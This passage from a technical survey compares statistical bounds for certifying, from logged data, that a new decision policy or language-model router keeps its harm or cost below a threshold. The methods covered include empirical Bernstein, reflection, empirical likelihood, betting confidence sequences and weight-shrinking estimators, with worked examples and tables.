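A tester can also choose a threshold and solve for the confidence level at which the policy would pass. Setting L equal to the threshold and substituting x² for ln(2/δ) turns the formula into a quadratic equation in x, and its positive solution gives δ = 2·exp(−x²). For the 100-episode log without harm and a threshold of 0.2, δ is 0.012, so the policy would pass at 98.8% confidence. For a threshold of 0.1, the formula gives a value above 1, which means no confidence.

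Even an exact bound offers weaker protection when the test is run repeatedly. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* put the chance of at least one false approval over k rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 5% and 18 rounds, as in a Mountain Car run of 900 episodes, the corrected limit is 90%. An exact test whose real error rate is close to zero stays far below this limit, but a t or bootstrap test whose real error rate is near or above 5% lacks that margin.

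### When the direct bound is better than reflection

Reflection helps in the harmful-action example because harm occurs on the one action with a large weight. The direct bound is better on other logs, sometimes by a wide margin. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) studies routers, which are rules that choose which language model answers each request. Before switching to a new router, an operator may want proof that at most 5% of requests will cost more than a set budget.

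The operator can use the log to compute an upper bound on the weighted share of requests over budget, either directly or by reflection, which means computing a lower bound on the weighted share within budget and subtracting it from 1. Both methods can use the empirical Bernstein bound. Each request involves only one decision, so the largest weight is known and moderate.

Bourigault and Bourigault compared the two methods on RouterBench, a set of 36,481 prompts with recorded answers and costs from five models. They measured how many logged requests each method needed to certify one of 32 candidate routers 90% of the time. The share of traffic that the old router assigned at random determines the largest importance weight.

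| Random share of traffic | Largest weight | Bound on over-budget share | Bound on within-budget share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 50% | 10 | 3,600 | 12,700 |
| 20% | 25 | 8,600 | 13,700 |

With fully random traffic, reflection needs 14 times as much data because the weighted within-budget indicator has a much higher variance than the weighted over-budget indicator. Suppose a router always picks one model for a given request and exceeds the budget 2.5% of the time. Its weights are 5 when the old router picked the same model and 0 otherwise. The weighted over-budget indicator is almost always 0 and has a variance of 0.12. The weighted within-budget indicator often switches between 0 and 5 and has a variance of 3.9. In the harmful-action example, the weighted cost has a variance of 0.99, and reflection lowers it to 0.008 because all of the ordinary episodes have the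 same weight.

The difference becomes permanent if a monitoring system stores only weighted totals for the requests within budget and deletes the rest. Bourigault and Bourigault prove that, for a family of problems with rare actions, no method that uses only the weighted within-budget indicators can avoid this difference, which is a factor of about 19, up to constants, for a 95% requirement. The system can prevent this by storing two more numbers for each router, the sum of all the weights and the sum of their squares. Subtracting the within-budget totals from these gives the over-budget totals, from which the tester can compute the direct empirical Bernstein bound exactly.

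This changed which router the procedure deployed. With 3,640 logged requests, the recovered bound certified a router in all 300 simulated logs, and the deployed routers had an average answer quality of 0.607. The within-budget bound certified a router in 0.3% of logs, so the procedure almost always fell back on a reference router with a quality of 0.305. Neither bound certified an unsafe router in any of these logs.

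A tester with the full log can compute both the direct and the reflected bound, but reporting the lower one requires computing each at δ/2. Halving δ raises an exact bound only slightly. In the 100-episode log without harm, the reflected U rises from 0.17 to 0.185.

Bourigault and Bourigault split δ in the same way to test all 32 routers on one log, with δ/32 for each. This only roughly doubles the range term, because the term depends on the logarithm of δ. In a separate simulation, a rule that did not correct for the search made false certifications about 10% of the time, against a nominal 5%. Holding back part of the data for a final test, as Thomas and colleagues do, required 1.4 to 1.9 times as many requests as a related bound that used the whole log. The correction helps Student's t and the bootstrap much less, because it would lower their nominal error rate to 0.16% per router, and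 the relative error of a t upper bound on skewed costs grows as δ shrinks.

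## Other bounds built for large weights

The capped bound in the previous section is exact, but in long episodes it discards much of the weight, and the tester must use part of the log to choose the cap. Other methods avoid a hard cap. Some rely on importance weights averaging 1, some rely only on weighted returns being nonnegative, and some shrink large weights gradually.

We can compare the bounds on the 100-episode log without harm. The new policy's true expected cost is 0.1, the ordinary t bound is 0, and the reflected empirical Bernstein bound is 0.17. All the bounds below use δ = 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

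### Empirical likelihood

Empirical likelihood considers every distribution Q of weights and returns that could have produced the log. The likelihood of Q is the product of the probabilities it gives to the logged pairs. Karampatziakis and colleagues compute their interval as follows:

1. Keep only distributions whose average weight is exactly 1.
2. Find the highest likelihood that any of them reaches.
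3. Keep the distributions whose likelihood is at least a fixed fraction of that maximum.
4. Report the lowest and highest values of E[wG] among them.

A chi-squared approximation puts the fraction at 15% for a two-sided 95% interval and 26% for a single bound with δ = 0.05.

The condition on the average weight matters most when the log lacks large weights. In the log without harm, all 100 weights are 0.909, so no distribution confined to the logged values can average 1. The best-fitting distribution has to put 1% of its probability on an unseen episode with the largest possible weight, 10, because 0.99 × 0.909 + 0.01 × 10 = 1. The old policy also takes the harmful action 1% of the time.

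The log has no information about the cost of the unseen episode, so the upper bound gives it a cost of 1. This alone makes the expected cost 0.1. Accepting distributions with as little as 26% of the maximum likelihood raises U to 0.112, just above the true cost. (In practice, the tester computes this upper bound by reflection.)

However, the bound is approximate because the chi-squared approximation is accurate only in large logs. Suppose the two policies are identical, so every weight is 1, and 2% of episodes cause harm. In 13.3% of 100-episode logs, no harm appears and U is 0.013, which is below the true rate of 0.02. The error rate is therefore 13.3% instead of 5%, even though the weights don't vary. The average-weight condition corrects errors caused by missing weight, but not errors that occur when the log happens to miss harmful episodes with ordinary weights.

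Karampatziakis and colleagues prove a finite-sample limit on the bias of a related estimate of the difference in value between the new and old policies. With 100 episodes and a largest weight of 10, that limit is 4.8, although the difference itself cannot exceed 1.

The tester needs to know the largest possible weight but needs no unknown moments, and the old policy may change while the log accumulates. On 40 classification data sets with an old policy that explored at random 5% of the time, the method's point estimate was significantly more accurate than the plain average on 26 and less accurate on 3. Compared with the self-normalised estimate, it was more accurate on 5 and less accurate on 1, with no clear difference on the other 34. The paper covers one-step decisions. A tester could treat a whole episode as one record, but the largest weight in the first 20-step example would then be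 127,000.

### A self-normalised lower bound with a proof

Kuzborskij and colleagues start from the self-normalised estimate m and subtract allowances for its variation and its bias. With x = ln(2/δ), their bound is

L = B·(m − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

with m − ε and L itself set to zero if they are negative.

The term ε limits how far m can stray from its average. It relies on the Efron–Stein approach, which measures an estimate's variability by replacing one episode at a time with a fresh draw and adding up the squared changes. Replacing episode k changes m by at most its share of the total weight plus the new draw's share. The bound therefore needs only the weights, which the tester simulates by redrawing actions as described earlier. Two averages of the summed squares, V and U_V, then give

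ε = √[2(V + U_V)(x + ½ ln(1 + V/U_V))].

V depends partly on the logged weights, and U_V is its average over fresh weights.

The factor B corrects for the pull toward the old policy. It is close to 1 when the total weight rarely falls far below n, and smaller when a few episodes carry much of the total. In the harmful-actions example with 100 episodes, B is about 0.93. In Kuzborskij and colleagues' real data sets, it fell to 0.56 for one policy evaluated on 1,484 examples, but was at least 0.89 on the larger data sets. The last term, √(x/(2n)), allows for chance variation in which situations the log contains.

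This bound holds at every sample size, but it is loose. If the two policies are identical and the log has 10,000 episodes, B is almost exactly 1, ε is 0.080, and the last term is 0.014. L is 0.094 below the estimate, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 0.012. With 100 episodes, ε rises to 0.80. The Efron–Stein term allows for the largest change an episode could cause, so it does not shrink when the returns hardly vary.

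The printed pseudocode appears to square only the logged episode's share and leave out the replacement's, so implementations should follow the theorem instead. With equal weights, this omission makes V four times too small and halves ε. Simulation error also reduces the confidence. If the tester checks three simulated quantities for convergence at every doubling up to 1,024 rounds, the total error limit rises from 2e^(−x) to 32e^(−x). Keeping it at 5% then requires x = 6.5 instead of 3.7.

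The proof assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns 1 and all others earn 0, as when a classifier chooses labels. This assumption fits poorly if a cost test reflects the cost C into a reward 1 − C, because every harmless action then earns 1 and most situations have several harmless actions. Kuzborskij and colleagues say that their concentration inequality should in principle also give an upper bound, but they do not derive one, and they leave long episodes to future work.

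On a synthetic problem with five actions, the bound picked the best of three policies in all ten trials at each of three log sizes, for an average reward of 1.00. Choosing by the empirical likelihood bound gave average rewards of 0.82 to 0.88. Ranking policies is less demanding than a safety test, though, because a bound that is equally loose for every policy still ranks them correctly.

### Betting against a proposed mean

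A betting bound tests a proposed value ν for the mean by imagining a gambler who bets that the true mean is higher. The gambler starts with 1 unit of wealth and stakes a fraction b of it on each episode. Each staked unit returns Y/ν, where Y is the weighted return, and the gambler keeps the rest. After n episodes the wealth is

W_n(ν) = (1 − b + b·Y₁/ν) × … × (1 − b + b·Y_n/ν).

If ν is the true mean, each factor has an expected value of 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Since wealth is never negative, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, by Markov's inequality. The tester rejects every ν for which the wealth exceeds 1/δ. A smaller ν makes every payout larger, so the tester rejects all values below some point, which is L.

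Take the log without harm and use reflection, so Y = w·(1 − C) is 0.909 in every episode. With δ = 0.05 the gambler must reach 20. A stake of b = 0.5 gives:

| Proposed mean ν | Factor per episode | Wealth after 100 episodes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.0165 | 5.2 | keep |
| 0.857 | 1.0304 | 20 | boundary |
| 0.85 | 1.0348 | 30.5 | reject |

L is 0.857, so the upper bound U on cost is 0.143. If one of the 100 episodes had been harmful, its Y would have been 0 and the gambler would have lost half the wealth, but U would have risen to only 0.155.

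The stake affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it holds. Staking everything would lower U to 0.118 in the log with no harmful episodes, but a single harmful episode would then reduce the gambler's wealth to zero and leave U at 1. The stake may change from one episode to the next as long as it depends only on earlier episodes. A tester who tries several stakes on the finished log and reports the lowest U loses the guarantee, unless the calculation corrects for the search.

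Ville's inequality strengthens Markov's by showing that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ, over an endless series of episodes, is also at most δ. The bounds computed after each episode are therefore all valid at once, and statisticians call them a confidence sequence. A tester can check a fixed policy after every episode and stop when it passes, with a total error rate of at most δ. In contrast, the corrected limit for 18 rounds of the repeated test in the previous section was 90%. The guarantee covers only one policy, so a procedure that proposes a new candidate each round must still divide δ among the candidates.

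### Off-policy betting bounds

When values have a known range, a gambler can bet that the mean is higher or lower. Importance weights may have no useful upper limit, so a single very large value could leave a gambler who bet on a lower mean with negative wealth. The one-sided bet above avoids this. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues used it for off-policy tests in 2022, setting the stake from a running estimate of the variance and obtaining upper bounds by reflection.

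That rule needs a starting guess for the variance. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) removes the guess by using Cover's universal portfolio, an investment strategy from information theory. The portfolio splits the initial unit among all constant stakes between 0 and 1 and lets each share grow separately. Its total is at least the wealth of the best constant stake in hindsight divided by √(π(n + 1)), and this divisor is 17.8 for n = 100 episodes. The tester can instead compute the best constant stake's wealth and divide it by the same number, which is faster but gives a slightly looser bound. In the log without harm, the full portfolio gives U = 0.128 and the faster version gives 0.143.

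Neither version needs the largest weight, a moment or a tuning constant. They also apply to whole episodes, because the proof requires only nonnegative values with a constant mean. For the first 20-step example with every return equal to 1, calculating from the average growth of log wealth gives these typical lower bounds:

| Episodes | Capped empirical Bernstein, best cap | Penalised betting bound |
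|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The true value is 1. For a harmless policy in the same example, the reflected upper bound on cost would be about 0.8 with 10,000 episodes and 0.33 with a million. Betting uses the data better than capping does, but long episodes remain difficult.

Ryu and colleagues also prove how quickly L approaches the mean μ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap between them is at most the larger of √(48σ²F/n) and 12μF/n, where σ² is the variance and F = ln(√(π(n + 1))/δ²). The tester needs σ² to predict the gap, but not to compute L. The large constants make this limit loose. In the reflected 100-episode example, the limit is 0.96, while the actual gap in a log without harm is about 0.04.

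In one of their simulations, the weights are so extreme that the variance of the weighted returns is infinite. The speed result does not apply there, but the betting bound still holds. Over 100 logs of up to 10,000 decisions, it stayed stable, while the empirical Bernstein curve jumped whenever a large value arrived. The comparison somewhat favors betting, because the empirical Bernstein formula in that simulation omitted the range term and therefore had no guarantee.

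Another experiment compared bounds for choosing among 56 policies, using three data sets and three log sizes. The betting bound had the highest average improvement in three of the nine settings, including one tie. In the other six, its difference from the leader was not statistically significant. With 50 runs per setting, these results suggest that the betting bound is competitive but not clearly best. All the off-policy experiments involved one-step decisions, and none measured the error rate of an upper bound on cost.

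### Treating the two tails separately

One huge weight can make an average of nonnegative weighted values far too high, but not far too low. *Importance-weighted offline learning done right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2024) is based on this difference. Earlier analyses had used the same symmetric inequality for both overestimates and underestimates.

To control averages that are too high, they add a constant γ to the old policy's probability in each weight, giving π_e/(π_b + γ). An action with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 then has a weight of 1.67 instead of 10 if γ is 0.05. Write Z for the return multiplied by this smaller weight. For one-step decisions with returns between 0 and 1, 2γZ is never more than ln(1 + 2γX). The expected value of exp(2γZ) is therefore at most 1 + 2γμ, which is at most exp(2γμ). Applying Markov's inequality to the product over all n episodes gives the exact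 lower bound

L = Z̄ − ln(1/δ)/(2γn).

This is close to a betting argument with a fixed stake. The tester must choose γ before seeing the test data. With γ = 0.15, reflection gives U = 0.31 on the log that contains no harm.

Averages that are too low need no change to the weights. For independent nonnegative values,

Pr(X̄ ≤ μ − t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2E[X²])).

Kuzborskij and colleagues use this inequality to keep the sum of the weights from being too small. It also gives a direct upper bound on cost:

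U = X̄ + √(2 ln(1/δ)·E[w²]/n),

because a cost between 0 and 1 makes E[X²] at most E[w²]. The bound is exact if the second moment of the weights comes from the policies and not from the log. In the harmful-actions example E[w²] is 1.82, so a log without harm gives U = 0.33.

For long episodes, the tester can compute the sum Σ π_e(a|s)²/π_b(a|s) over actions a in every situation s that the new policy might reach. If this sum never exceeds m, E[w²] is at most mᵀ for T steps. In the first 20-step example, m is 1.64, and the bound for a harmless policy is 0.34 with a million episodes, about the same as the reflected betting bound. With 10,000 episodes, the bound is useless because the margin is 3.4.

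### Power-mean weights

Smooth transforms pull large weights down without a sudden cutoff. Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, replace each weight with a power mean of w and 1:

w′ = [(1 − λ)·wˢ + λ]^(1/s).

Their 2021 conference paper introduced the method, and the 2025 journal version extends the analysis to a range of values for s. Their experiments mostly use s = −1, which gives

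w′ = w / (1 − λ + λw).

A weight of 1 stays at 1, and no transformed weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 10 becomes 5.3 and a weight of 127,000 becomes 10. The formula is smooth, so gradient-based policy training can use it directly.

Power-mean weights are not a safe substitute for capped weights in a lower bound, because the formula also raises weights below 1. In the harmful-actions example with 1 − C as the return, the usual weight rises from 0.909 to 0.917, and the mean of the weighted returns is 0.908, above the true value of 0.9. A valid lower bound on this mean can therefore exceed the policy's true value. The mean cost under the transformed weights is 0.053, while the true mean cost is 0.1.

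Metelli and colleagues handle this by including the bias in the margin. When the second moment of the weights is finite and n is large enough, setting λ = √[2 ln(1/δ)/(n·E[w²])] keeps the error in either direction below

(7/3)·√(2 ln(1/δ)·E[w²]/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The result therefore gives both a lower bound on return and an upper bound on cost, at finite sample sizes, but only if the tester knows E[w²] or a limit on it. In the log without harm, U is 0.77. That is much worse than the 0.33 from unmodified weights and the same second moment, because the inequality for averages that are too low is already well suited to a cost.

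The journal version also proves that, for some pairs of distributions, every estimate has an error of at least √(ln(1/δ)·E[w²]/(6n)) with probability at least δ. The power-mean error has the same form, apart from a constant factor. In the proof, a rare outcome is missing from the log, and the data cannot show whether it is very good or very bad.

Plain importance weighting does worse in the tails. In some cases, its error is at least √[(E[w²] − 1)/(e·δ·n)] with probability at least δ, and for self-normalised weights the error is at least half that. These limits depend on 1/δ, whereas the best achievable error depends on ln(1/δ), so lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the limits by 7.1 but the best achievable error by only 1.5. In the proof for plain weighting, the log that produces the large error contains a rare high-weight outcome exactly once, which pushes the estimate away from zero.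 With returns between 0 and 1, the estimate is then too high, so this problem affects lower bounds on return but not direct upper bounds on cost.

Metelli and colleagues also show how to choose λ from the log by solving an equation that uses the transformed weights. The margin still cannot be computed, because the error bound contains E[w²]. With s = −1, the guarantee also needs a finite third moment and a very large log. Under the setting they recommend, one of the required sample sizes grows as the seventh power of E[w²]. In the 20-step example, E[w²] is about 20,000, so this sample size is around 10³⁰ episodes.

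The data-driven choice of λ nonetheless did best in the paper's main simulation. The old and new policies were normal distributions with variances of 1 and 1.9, and the outcome ranged from −100 to 100. With 1,000 samples, its mean absolute error was 2.1, compared with 5.8 for plain weighting, 5.1 for self-normalised weighting and 3.5 for the power mean with the theoretical λ. But the third moment of the weights is infinite at this variance ratio, so the method's guarantee does not apply to this simulation. The evaluation experiments measured only the size of errors, not the coverage of bounds.

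### The log-sum-exponential estimate

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, transform the whole weighted return, not only the weight. For a chosen λ below zero, their estimate is

(1/λ)·ln[(1/n)·Σ exp(λX_i)].

When λ is negative, exp(λX_i) approaches zero as X_i grows, so making a large value even larger barely changes the estimate. The log of 20 episodes, with nineteen values of about 0.2 and one of 6.2, has an average of 0.5, but the estimate with λ = −1 is 0.25. Raising the large value to 6,200 would change the estimate by about 0.0001. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the ordinary average.

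The estimate can never exceed the ordinary average, which makes it cautious for a return and dangerous for a cost. A lower bound is easy to obtain. Each exp(λX_i) lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits its mean, and

L = (1/λ)·ln[(1/n)·Σ exp(λX_i) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))]

is exact for any λ fixed in advance. It needs no moment and applies to episodes of any length. By reflection with λ = −1, it gives U = 0.36 in the log without harm.

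Behnamnia and colleagues prove bounds for learning one-step policies when the rewards themselves may be unbounded. They assume a known upper limit ν on the mean of X raised to the power 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, and bound the estimation error from both sides at finite n. The variance may be infinite when ε is below 1. The error shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is the usual 1/√n when ε is 1. A safety tester rarely knows ν, and estimating it from the log brings back the original problem that the log is missing large values.

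In the simplest simulation, values came from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with a mean of 1. With 10,000 samples, the estimator's mean squared error was 0.05, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary average. But because λ stayed at −0.1, the estimate remained about 0.16 too low at every sample size. In an off-policy test with unbounded rewards, its mean squared error was 0.67, while truncated and power-mean weights both had errors above 130. Those two methods limit only the weights and could do little about extreme rewards, so the estimator's advantage over them disappears when returns are scaled to between 0 and 1.

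### How the bounds compare

The last column of the table gives the upper bound on cost from the 100-episode log that contains no harm. The "low-average bound" is the direct upper bound that uses E[w²].

| Method | Proved at finite n | What the tester must know besides the log and both policies | Return or cost | Episode length | U (true cost 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | no | largest weight | both, cost by reflection | one step | 0.11 |
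| Self-normalised with Efron–Stein term | yes | that one action per situation earns 1 | return | one step | none derived |
| Betting with universal portfolio | yes | nothing | both, cost by reflection | any, tested on one step | 0.13 |
| Added constant γ | yes | nothing, but γ fixed in advance | both, cost by reflection | one step | 0.31 |
| Low-average bound | yes | E[w²] or a limit on it | cost | any | 0.33 |
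| Power mean | yes | E[w²] or a limit on it | both | any, tested on one step | 0.77 |
| Log-sum-exponential, published bound | yes | a moment of the weighted return | both | one step | depends on the moment |
| Log-sum-exponential with Hoeffding | yes | nothing, but λ fixed in advance | both, cost by reflection | any | 0.36 |
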